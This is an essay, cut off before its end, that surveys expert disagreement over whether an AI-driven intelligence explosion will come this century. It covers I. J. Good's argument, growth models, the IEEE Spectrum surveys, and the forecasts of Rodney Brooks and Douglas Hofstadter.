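# Expert disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion will happen this century

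## What an intelligence explosion is and what experts dispute

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems themselves. The idea is that once machines can do the work of improving machines, advances that would otherwise take years could arrive within months or less. Older writing often calls this the singularity, a looser term that also covers the social upheaval people expect to follow. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion within a few years, some think it is a century or more away, and some think it will never happen.

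### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the idea its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. What he drew from the definition takes up only a few lines. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

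1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would outdo people at it, and could therefore design a machine better than any that people have built, itself included.
4. That better machine could do the same in its turn, and so could its successors.
5. So machine intelligence would climb explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

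The second line is hard to dispute. The first is a claim about what is possible and gives no date. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error does not affect the other four lines.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth line, that the process repeats. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies this repetition. Repetition alone is also not enough for an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent more capable, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and the gains keep halving. The process never stops, yet no machine ever becomes more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

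Now suppose that every generation adds the full 10 per cent but takes half as long as the one before it, so that the first takes a year, the second six months and the third three. Fifty generations fit into less than two years, and the last machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. Taken literally, this is absurd, since the fiftieth design cycle would last less than a ten-millionth of a second. Any real process would have to depart from this pattern at some point, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per generation can shrink to zero. Still, this case is an explosion and the earlier one is not, even though both satisfy the first four lines of the argument.

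### Three questions in one

Arguments about whether an intelligence explosion will happen this century usually involve three questions. The first is when human-level AI, which can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, will arrive. The second is whether progress will speed up once AI is building AI. The third is how far and how fast the process will go before it levels off.

People can agree about when human-level AI will arrive but disagree about whether it will soon set off an intelligence explosion, or the reverse, as three invented researchers illustrate. Anna expects human-level AI in 2040 and an explosion by 2042. Boris also expects human-level AI in 2040, but he thinks each advance in AI will be harder to find than the last, so the new machine researchers will only keep progress at its old pace. He accepts that some new kind of computer might set off an explosion around 2140.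 Clara agrees with Anna that human-level AI would set off an explosion within two years, but she doesn't expect human-level AI before 2140.

Anna and Boris expect the machines to arrive at the same time, but their dates for the explosion are a century apart. Anna's and Clara's dates for the explosion are also a century apart, but only because they disagree about when the machines will arrive. Boris and Clara would both tick "not this century" on a questionnaire, with nearly the same date in mind, even though they disagree about almost everything that leads to the explosion. If a machine could do any office job in 2041, that would show Clara's forecast was wrong but would not count against Boris's.

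In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 22 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies argue that AI companies may well automate their own research and development (R&D) before most other work (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). This work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and the companies have the expertise and a strong commercial motive. If the researchers are right, an explosion could begin while machines are still much worse than people at many other things. A forecast of when AI will reach human level at everything would then be a poor guide to when the explosion will begin, and might give too late a date.

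Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that packs years of advances into months or less. They concede that this definition is tricky to make measurable and leave that for later work. So there is no agreed threshold at which fast progress becomes an explosion, which may explain some of the disagreement about dates.

In the simplest model of the feedback loop that Ord discusses, the speed at which capability rises depends on how much capability there already is. The model is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability and k is a constant. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and each doubling of capability takes as long as the last. If p is above 1, growth accelerates, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If p is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer, even though AI is building AI the whole time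 and capability keeps rising.

If p is above 1, the equation has capability reaching infinity at a definite date, which is the origin of the mathematical sense of "singularity". Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes this will happen. The model may fit well for a while and then break down, much as exponential growth describes an animal population at first but fails once the animals run out of room.

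The last of the three questions is whether the ceiling on AI progress sits a little above present systems or many orders of magnitude above them. In a course that Ord finds plausible, human researchers at first drive steady exponential progress, and the growth rate climbs as AI takes over more of the research. When the research loop can get no shorter, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed, and it eventually flattens out. It could flatten at the limits of what any mind could do, or far earlier, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks allow, or when the available training data holds too little about some kinds of task. Chan and colleagues also accept that physical and computational limits must eventually make progress fade, so both sources agree that a ceiling exists.

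### Loops, chips and yardsticks

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. The term is sometimes used as a synonym for an intelligence explosion, which is misleading because recursive self-improvement is already under way. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but judge that the resulting productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include loops in which people do nearly all the work and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, but AI might differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation the machines would take over.

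AI can drive the loop by improving software or hardware. Software here means the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into AI, and hardware means the chips and the number of them. A software-driven intelligence explosion would not need more or better chips. Its loop can be short, since a company can put an improved system to work on the next one almost at once. A hardware loop takes longer because factories and data centres take years to build.

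In Ord's examples, designing a successor to the machines that print the finest chip patterns might take decades, finding a better way to train a model from scratch might take months, and improving a scaffold (the program around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) might take seconds. But the quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects each of them to stop producing gains soon if nothing else improves. Someone who doubts that software alone is enough, but expects an explosion once AI also designs chips and runs the factories, can therefore predict a date decades later than a colleague who agrees with them about nearly everything else.

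Whether AI progress is accelerating may depend partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithm of an underlying playing strength, so Ord observes that one could equally say the programs have improved exponentially. He thinks overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

Two measures of AI progress come up often in the current debate. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many separate tests into a single score for each model. Neither measures intelligence as such. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability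 on the kinds of computer task in the test, and that a system could have that reliability and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

### The positions in 2008

Experts already disagreed before the recent boom. In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report, *The Singularity* (2008), which combined long articles with short answers from ten well-known scientists, engineers and investors. According to a biology blogger's summary of the issue, also titled *The Singularity* (2008), only three of the ten expected a singularity within 70 years: John Casti, who models complex systems; Eric Hahn, a software entrepreneur; and Jim Fruchterman, the founder of a technology non-profit.

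The psychologist Steven Pinker was at the "never" end. He saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He said that people can picture all sorts of futures, and listed ones from his childhood that never arrived, including domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. He added that raw processing power does not magically solve problems. Both points are fair objections to forecasts based on chip speeds. They are weaker against Good, who never mentions processing power and whose argument depends on what a capable enough designer could do. Pinker's examples show that an imaginable future may not arrive, but they give no particular reason to think that this one won't.

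Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic and doubted that anything of the kind would happen "at least for a long time". He said he didn't know why he felt that way, but he noted that people can use their fingers, and he could not see machines closing that gap even if they became intellectually more capable than humans. That leaves nearly all of Good's argument intact, because machines could improve their own software without fingers. Moore's doubt has more force if machines would have to build chip factories, or if "human-level" includes physical work such as plumbing.

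The report also included a range of views between "never" and "soon". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the next couple of centuries, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected a period of gradual change with no single moment of take-off. Gordon Bell, a computer designer at Microsoft, basically supported the idea but had trouble seeing the particular steps that would take exponential growth from one stage to the next. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had the shortest timelines, which both measured in decades.

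Jeff Hawkins gave opposite answers to two questions that most of the other nine treated as one. Hawkins had founded Palm Computing and was by then developing a computer memory system based on the human neocortex. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, but he said that a singularity, in the sense of machines designing machines in an exponential rise of intelligence, would never happen. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and much less from brain size or algorithms. He also argued that exponential growth always meets a limit because it uses up matter, energy and time exponentially.

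He is right that limits must eventually end the rise, but this proves less than he wanted, because hardly anyone denies it and it leaves open how high the rise goes first. Growth that stopped after compressing thirty years of progress into one would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense that Chan and colleagues use. His remark about experience is a stronger objection. If each new machine had to spend years learning from the world, a better design would not quickly lead to a better designer, and self-improvement would be slow however clever the machines were.

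Some of the scepticism in 2008 concerned machine consciousness and escaping death rather than an intelligence explosion. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction in IEEE Spectrum, the editor Glenn Zorpette complained that the debate was too fixated on avoiding death, and he placed the idea of a conscious machine at the centre of every version of the singularity. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) saw no reason in theory why a machine could not be conscious, though they thought that building one was a very long way off. These points have little bearing on Good's argument, which requires machines that design well, whether or not they feel anything. Doubts about uploading a mind into a computer may also be sound without making an intelligence explosion any less likely.

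In June 2017, the magazine again surveyed a range of technologists, this time about machines that rival human abilities across the board. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) suggests that their answers varied almost as widely as before. The question was narrower, however, because a date for human-level AI settles when Anna's and Clara's explosions begin but settles nothing for Boris.

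Here, a pessimist is someone who expects the intelligence explosion to be far off or never to come, whether or not they would welcome it. Good believed that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The science writer John Horgan argued in the 2008 report that neuroscientists had no idea how a brain makes a conscious mind, but he began by saying that he would love to believe the singularity was near. Chan and colleagues think an explosion might come soon and want governments to work out now how to slow and constrain it.

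## Rodney Brooks's case for more than a century

Rodney Brooks, an Australian-born roboticist, thinks machines with human-level minds are possible but a very long way off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), he co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and directed the computer science and AI laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes warehouse and factory robots. He began graduate work in AI in January 1976 and has lived through several booms that ended badly.

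In the 2008 magazine report *The Singularity*, Brooks wrote that people are machines made of billions of biomolecules that interact according to the rules of physics and chemistry. He saw no reason in principle why, if we learned the rules that govern our brains, we couldn't reproduce them in silicon and steel. He believed the result would have real intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. But he expected machines to get smarter one generation at a time while people put more and more technology into their own bodies, so the singularity would be "a period, not an event".

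He strongly suspected that no such machine would exist before 2030. Any true artificial general intelligence, he wrote, would have to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, use its hands like a six-year-old and understand other people like an eight-year-old. Building a machine that could do all four might take 10 years or 100. He also allowed that some essential part of intelligence might not be computation, in which case researchers would first need a new conceptual framework.

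A forecast of 10 to 100 years is close to an admission that nobody knows. Nine years later Brooks was much more definite.

### The question he answered in 2017

In its 2017 survey, IEEE Spectrum asked when we will have computers as capable as the brain. Brooks changed the question to when computers or robots will be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that it will take well over 100 years, maybe many hundreds. He gave 50 to 100 years for machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs.

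The economist Robin Hanson also gave a long estimate of two to four centuries, or about one century if people manage to copy brains into computers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought it could take machines 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people do. Ray Kurzweil's estimate was 2029.

The rewriting makes Brooks's number hard to compare with the others, because a date for several things together can't be earlier than the date for the slowest of them. A forecaster might expect machines to reason as well as scientists in 2045, match human hands in 2070 and be recognisably conscious in 2150. She would answer Brooks's question with 2150, even if she thought machines could take over AI research in 2045. Brooks gave no separate dates for the parts, so "well over 100 years" could be far later than the date he would give for a machine that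 does AI research well, which is all that Good's argument requires.

Brooks has separate grounds for rejecting an early singularity, which he set out in a September 2017 essay on seven errors people make in predicting AI (Brooks 2017). He wrote that having a lot of computer power does not mean we are close to programs that can do AI research and rewrite their own code. As evidence, he said that no existing program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class.

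This remark bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than anything else Brooks has written on the subject, and it has aged badly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that coding assistants had evolved rapidly over the previous year or so, and called this real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field". AI systems now write most of an AI company's code, which is only part of doing research, so a gap remains. But Brooks had used the first-month student to show how far away self-improving programs were, and programs reached that student's level in less than nine years.

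He was also sceptical of simulating a brain neuron by neuron, the other route that believers in the singularity often mention. Biologists had known the full wiring of a worm with 302 neurons for about thirty years, but the project to simulate it was, by its own account, less than half finished. That is a good reason to expect whole-brain simulation to come late, but it has no bearing on language models, which don't simulate a brain.

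### His reasons for a late date

Brooks argues that exponential growth eventually ends, and he uses the iPod as an example. The storage on a model costing about $400 doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 gigabytes in 2007. Another ten years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone on sale that year held 256 and cost more than $400. Customers stopped wanting more storage once a pocket device could hold anyone's whole music collection.

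According to Brooks, exponential growth can fail because it reaches a physical limit or because demand runs out, or the process may never have been exponential. He puts AI in the last group. Chip makers could repeat one trick for fifty years, since a circuit that registers "yes" or "no" still works when it uses half as many electrons. AI research has no such trick. Deep learning, the method behind the recent boom, took thirty years to develop, and Brooks calls its success an isolated event that nobody predicted. Others may follow, but no law governs how often.

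This is a sound objection to anyone who uses the price of chips to predict machine minds, but it is a weaker argument for a late date. If breakthroughs don't come at a fixed rate, the next one could be much less than a century away, and the conclusion should be something like the 2008 estimate of 10 to 100 years. To justify "well over 100", Brooks needs to say how many breakthroughs are missing and how long each will take.

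In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, posted on 1 August 2026, Brooks (2026) has since estimated that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and much longer if it contains a very hard step. By his count, the work that led from artificial neurons to today's language models took sixty years. At ten to twenty years each, five to ten ideas could be developed one after another in a century, and more if people work on several at once. So a date beyond 2117 requires either a long list of missing ideas or one that is harder than anything the field has solved. Both are possible, but Brooks argues for neither in the essay on errors.

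**People mistake performance for competence.** Brooks thinks that when people hear of a machine doing some task, they credit it with everything a person who could do that task would know. If someone told you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you would assume that they also know roughly what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not have answered any of those questions. Brooks makes a similar point about AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol but could not adapt to a small change in the rules, as a good human player can. If people keep overrating machines, they will keep thinking that general intelligence is closer than it is.

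The Frisbee example is out of date, since current chatbots that accept images can answer such questions easily, but the mistake it illustrates is still common. In a newer example from his own programming, Brooks asked ChatGPT how to adapt an old compiler to Apple's M1 chips. It gave detailed instructions that used plausible names for library functions that did not exist. A person who could write so fluently about that library would have known the library.

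But a machine might speed up AI research and still be hopeless at looking after a baby. Brooks could reply that research requires broad knowledge of how things usually go, for example to choose a problem or notice that a result is too good to be true. I think his argument from competence is strongest here, but his Frisbee example does little to settle whether research requires such knowledge.

**Deployment is slow.** Brooks has seen this in factories. Factories around the world, including new ones, run on controllers of a type introduced in 1968, and engineers still program them as if they were networks of 24-volt relays. One large manufacturer told him that it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later nobody had deployed self-driving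 cars at scale, and Brooks guessed that reaching that point could take four to six decades from 1987.

Brooks says that software also typically needs 20 years or more to scale up, even though copies cost nothing to make, because businesses wait to see how it works for others or don't want to change their habits. Work on the Linux operating system began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Technologies take even longer to reshape the world economy. Electrification, air transport and container shipping each needed more than fifty years of continuous use at scale. Brooks adds an example from his own work in *Deployment at scale takes decades*. Forty years ago he contributed to a field that is now central to drones and mobile robots, but it took thirty years to start becoming practical.

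All this evidence depends on a distinction between *capability*, which is what the best system can do anywhere, even once in a laboratory, and *deployment*, which is how widely people use it at a price and reliability they accept. Dickmanns's van had some of the capability for self-driving in 1987, but deployment of self-driving cars is still small. Brooks gives good reason to think that a machine that could do any office job in 2035 would not have replaced the world's office workers by 2036.

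An intelligence explosion, however, is a rise in capability. An AI company that builds a better research system can use it without having to persuade anyone else or rewire any equipment. Brooks himself notes that firms such as Facebook release new features almost hourly because new code costs so little to deploy. His examples do count against an explosion that depends on new chip factories and power stations, but for one driven by software, they mainly suggest that the rest of the world would feel the effects late.

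Brooks also objects to what he calls Hollywood scenarios, in which a superintelligence appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He writes that there will be quite annoying machines, and then "really grumpy" ones, long before there are any evil ones, so people will have plenty of time to adapt. That follows if the stages are years apart, but he can't assume they will be, because that is what the experts disagree about.

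**Perception and dexterity are hard.** This argument runs through Brooks's work, though it is not one of the seven errors. His early robotic insects convinced him that AI systems need bodies, and two of the four childhood abilities he listed in 2008 were recognising objects and using hands. In his latest version of the argument, he says a nine-year-old could do a delivery driver's job if the parcels were light. The child could climb out of a van, go up a staircase they don't know to a dark porch and work the handle of an unfamiliar kind of drop bin. Brooks knows of no robot demonstration remotely like this.

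Brooks thinks the companies building humanoid robots are training them the wrong way. He distinguishes a *situated* machine, which responds to the world as it currently is, from an *embodied* one, whose actions have physical consequences that it senses immediately. He argues that current training ignores weight, inertia and force, and so treats a robot as software with limbs attached. More data will not help much if the main problems lie in materials and mechanical design.

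Since 2008, though, perception has improved much faster than dexterity. Brooks himself says that neural networks unexpectedly far outperformed many older approaches to computer vision, and that language models have had real success with language. Jointed robot hands have improved very slowly. If all the childhood abilities have to arrive together, the date will depend on when robot hands are good enough. But AI research mostly needs the other abilities, except where it depends on physical experiments or on building chips.

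Brooks's best answer is that minds like ours grew out of bodies, and that software without a body will lack some kind of understanding that research requires. He may be right, but one would test this by looking at the research that software produces, since a robot dropping parcels is weak evidence either way.

### The dated predictions

Brooks has risked being proved wrong more than most people in this debate. On 1 January 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) began a list of forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. For some, he gives a year by which something will happen, and for many more, a year it will happen "no earlier than". He labels a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

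In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. He also keeps a 2017 snapshot of twenty predictions about self-driving cars by senior executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

Brooks almost made a wrong prediction about when bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. He acknowledges that he missed the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38 per cent a year. The miss is awkward for him because his main theme is how slowly hardware scales.

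Brooks answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. In 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would come from work already in print. His timing was good, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and became the big thing in 2023, and the key paper dated from June 2017. But he had no idea that it would be language models, and at the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

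The score is also a little generous, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning. The 2017 paper did contribute a new network design, but the field made its next major advance largely by scaling up the approach Brooks expected it to move beyond. This counts somewhat against his picture of rare and isolated breakthroughs.

One of Brooks's forecasts about cars came close to failing. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's self-driving taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking it as too pessimistic. The category is for cases where companies seem to have delivered what they promised but still rely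 on people behind the scenes.

Brooks has a case for putting cars that rely on remote human help in a separate category. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened thousands of traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle dark lights but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote workers. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Still, adding a category after the fact makes a forecast harder to prove wrong. A forecaster could protect a prediction about AI research in the same way, by saying that machines aren't really doing the research as long as a few people still help.

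In July 2026, Brooks scored seven more forecasts before their dates had arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). For example, he had said that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five in 2025 and promised ten for 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. After this scoring, 19 forecasts remained open, none with a date before 2030.

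A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them "not wrong". His results are therefore decent evidence that he is not too pessimistic about robots and cars, but they don't show that he can distinguish something 20 years away from something 200 years away. His forecast of more than a century depends on that ability.

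### What the record covers

Brooks's 2018 tables contain 43 predictions, if each row counts once. Eighteen are about cars, including flying and electric ones, and eleven are about spaceflight and very fast travel. Of the fourteen under robotics and AI, six are about robots and five are about what the press, academics and investors would be saying or doing. Only three are about AI software, and none is about when AI will do AI research. The table below gives a selection.

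| Prediction in 2018 | Date given | Brooks's account in 2026 | Bearing on AI research done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Ten cities likely in 2026 | Almost none |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task | Almost none |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress on jointed hands | Only where research needs physical work |
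| "Next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 | Some: it concerns how fast new methods arrive |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious patterns | Laboratory not before 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic: lasting memory still missing | Some: long projects need memory |
| AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Still open | Unclear |

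Brooks's forecast about a conversational agent is the most useful one for a pessimist. He expected the agent too soon, and in January 2026 he thought that language models would still need some form of episodic memory, and probably continuous updating, before they could carry a long context as people do. A researcher who forgot last month's failed experiments would waste a lot of time. But a single forecast that missed by a few years can't support an estimate of a century.

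Brooks's forecasts about driverless cars can't establish his case for more than a century either, for two reasons. First, deploying driverless cars is very different work from AI research. A driverless car encounters rare situations at speed with people in the road, and a mistake can kill someone. The company also has to build, license, clean and charge a fleet. When an AI system tries out a change to a training method in a data centre, a failure usually wastes only some computing time, and a test score often shows at once whether the change helped. Second, the forecasts all rest on much the same judgement, that deployment would be slower than executives promised. If that one judgement was right, most of the forecasts would be right too.

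Brooks could answer that driving also looked like a tractable software problem. It had rich backers and impressive demonstrations, yet the last few per cent of cases still took decades. Research may have its own equivalent of the dark traffic lights, where the system has to ask a person what to do. Suppose a company runs 1,000 research agents and each needs human judgement once a day. If the agents become ten times faster but get stuck equally often per task, they will ask 10,000 questions a day, and most of those questions will wait in a queue, as the cars did in San Francisco. For progress to accelerate, the share of work that needs a person has to keep falling. This is a serious objection, and it applies to AI research better than the arguments about factories or aircraft do.

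He could also point to those eighteen failed predictions by executives. People who sell a technology have been bad at predicting when it will arrive, and some of the shortest timelines for AI come from people who sell AI. That is a reason to discount those forecasts, but it does not by itself favour any particular later date.

When a reader suggested under the August post that technology cycles may be getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that everyone in his historical examples had made it. Past cases are a reasonable place to start, but container ships did not design their successors, and nobody expected electrification to take over the research that led to it. The case for an intelligence explosion is that AI will shorten the research stage itself. Brooks's figure of ten to twenty years per idea is based on research done by people, so we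 can't use it to estimate how long that stage would take if machines did most of the work.

His newer forecasts come a little closer to the question. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks made five for the period up to 1 January 2036:

- The successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide the fate of self-driving cars in the US.
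- Robot hands in practical use will remain "pathetic" beside human ones.
- Several candidates will emerge to replace the simple artificial neurons behind current AI, with no clear winner.
- Language models will need mechanisms that explain their outputs and keep them boxed in.

Brooks's prediction about artificial neurons is the most useful one to track. Today's networks use a model of the neuron that dates from 1960, and Brooks thinks the enormous cost of training and running them gives researchers a strong incentive to find a better one. He expects many interesting demonstrations but says ten years is too short for a clear winner to emerge. If AI systems did most of the research and found a clear winner by 2032, his forecast about the speed of AI research would be wrong. If no winner appears by then, that would fit his view, but it wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which could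 happen with the current neuron model.

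## Douglas Hofstadter's doubts and his change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter is an American cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds, music and mathematics. Like Rodney Brooks, he believed that machines could in principle think but that it would take a very long time. He based this on his view of what a mind is, whereas Brooks argues mostly from the history of technology. In 2023 Hofstadter publicly gave up his long timeline.

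### Why he expected a long wait

Hofstadter never thought a mind contained anything besides matter. A brain obeys physical law, so a computer could in principle simulate it. He thought philosophers such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus were calling AI impossible, and he regarded them as the "enemy".

Hofstadter's doubts were about how long AI would take to approach the human mind. In a podcast interview posted on 29 June 2023 and transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalled getting to know computers around 1960. A single typing error could ruin a program, and a working program did only what its instructions spelled out. Human thought seemed fluid to him by comparison. He saw AI as the art of making very rigid systems act as if they were fluid, and he expected it to take hundreds of years to get anywhere near a human mind.

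He thinks much of this fluidity comes from analogy, and that we understand a situation by finding its essence and ignoring nearly everything else about it. Suppose you tell a columnist that you haven't read his latest column, and he answers that he never wanted you to read it anyway. You think "sour grapes", because you have matched his remark to a category built from other episodes that share hardly any details with this one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis on analogy-making with Hofstadter, likes another of his examples, the habit of naming each new scandal something-gate after Watergate. People draw such analogies all the time without effort, but it is hard to see how a programmer could list in advance everything that might make two situations alike.

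Because of this view of thinking, Hofstadter judged progress in AI by how well researchers understood the mind, and by that measure the field had hardly advanced, even when machines did impressive things. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an excerpt from a magazine profile, Hofstadter did not think this helped explain how people play chess. He considered AI that ignored how people think a diversion, and he had distanced himself from the field almost as soon as he joined it.

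This also helps to explain his estimate. When he began working on AI in the 1970s, he thought the goal was "one hundred Nobel prizes away", a phrase he borrowed from the mathematician Jack Schwartz. Reaching it would take a century at a rate of one prize-worthy discovery about the mind each year, or a little over thirty years if all three of the yearly science prizes went to the subject.

The phrase also depends on the assumption that researchers have to understand how thought works before they can build a machine that thinks. If engineers could build one without that understanding, they might need very few of those hundred prize-winning discoveries.

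Hofstadter did not expect that to happen. After Deep Blue's victory, he wrote that he could imagine thought in silicon as easily as in carbon, but only once the hardware was as complex as a brain and had the same overall kind of mental architecture. He did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from anything much simpler. Language models later gave him reason to doubt this claim.

### Arguing with Kurzweil

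Hofstadter took an interest in the singularity around 1999, when Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared. He organised a symposium on superintelligent machines at Indiana University that year and another at Stanford in April 2000. Foresight Institute's *Controversial spiritual robots debate now online* lists Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Bill Joy among the Stanford participants. Hofstadter invited nobody who thought intelligence requires a biological brain, so the panel could not dismiss the subject as impossible.

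Soon afterwards he set out his philosophical reservations in the essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity". In May 2006 he spoke straight after Kurzweil at the first Singularity Summit, also at Stanford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) founded the conference with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. A blogger who attended, writing in *Is the singularity near?*, counted Hofstadter among the less hostile sceptics and thought his best point was the need for much more rigorous discussion of the subject.

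Another blog post, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, summarises his reply to Kurzweil at Stanford. Hofstadter doubted the short timescales, the talk of immortality and the curves that suddenly shoot upwards. But he was also concerned that mainstream scientists were not taking the core ideas seriously and had found no serious arguments against them. This complaint is awkward for a sceptic, because it implies that his own side had not made a serious case against the ideas either.

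Two years later, Hofstadter gave IEEE Spectrum a long timeline, reasoning that life and intelligence are far more complex than believers in the singularity seemed to think.

He also hoped he was right. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) links to an interview in which he said he preferred a world where computers are "still very very stupid". He thought human life would end if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass. He also said that Kurzweil was terrified of his own mortality and that this fear badly distorted his vision.

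Hofstadter strongly wanted human minds to be deep, and this may have lengthened his timeline for AI, just as a longing to live forever can shorten someone else's. In an interview quoted in *Hofstadter on AI*, he was asked whether thirty years of slow progress in AI had disappointed him. He said he would have been "extremely upset" had researchers come anywhere close to human intelligence, because it would have made him fear that our minds were not deep.

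### From chess to GPT-4

Hofstadter's first reason for doubt came from chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it was generally intelligent. He drew support from the psychologist and chess champion Eliot Hearst, who argued that programs would never reach the top without expert players' ability to recognise patterns on the board. Experiments had shown that experts rely on this ability, whereas programs searched through huge numbers of possible moves. Faster computers made searching good enough to win, and Hofstadter later said that he had been "dead wrong".

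At the time he concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, and that human intelligence was as profound as ever. This was reasonable for chess, since machines had beaten people at arithmetic decades earlier and nobody had thought less of the mind for it. But people can draw the same conclusion after every defeat, and each time fewer abilities remain that seem to need a deep mind.

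Music troubled him more. In the same book he had argued that a program would need emotions like ours before it could write beautiful music, and he said he would have staked his life on this. Then he came across EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that wrote pieces in the style of dead composers. He played one of its imitation Chopin mazurkas on his own piano, and its coherence deeply disturbed him. At the Eastman School of Music he had a pianist play two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the music theory and composition teachers thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

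In May 2014, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped lead Google's work on machine intelligence, invited Hofstadter to speak to about twenty of the company's engineers. Several of them said that reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when young had drawn them into AI. Hofstadter told them he was terrified, and that he found it baffling and horrifying that people were rushing ahead blindly. Mitchell describes the meeting in her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

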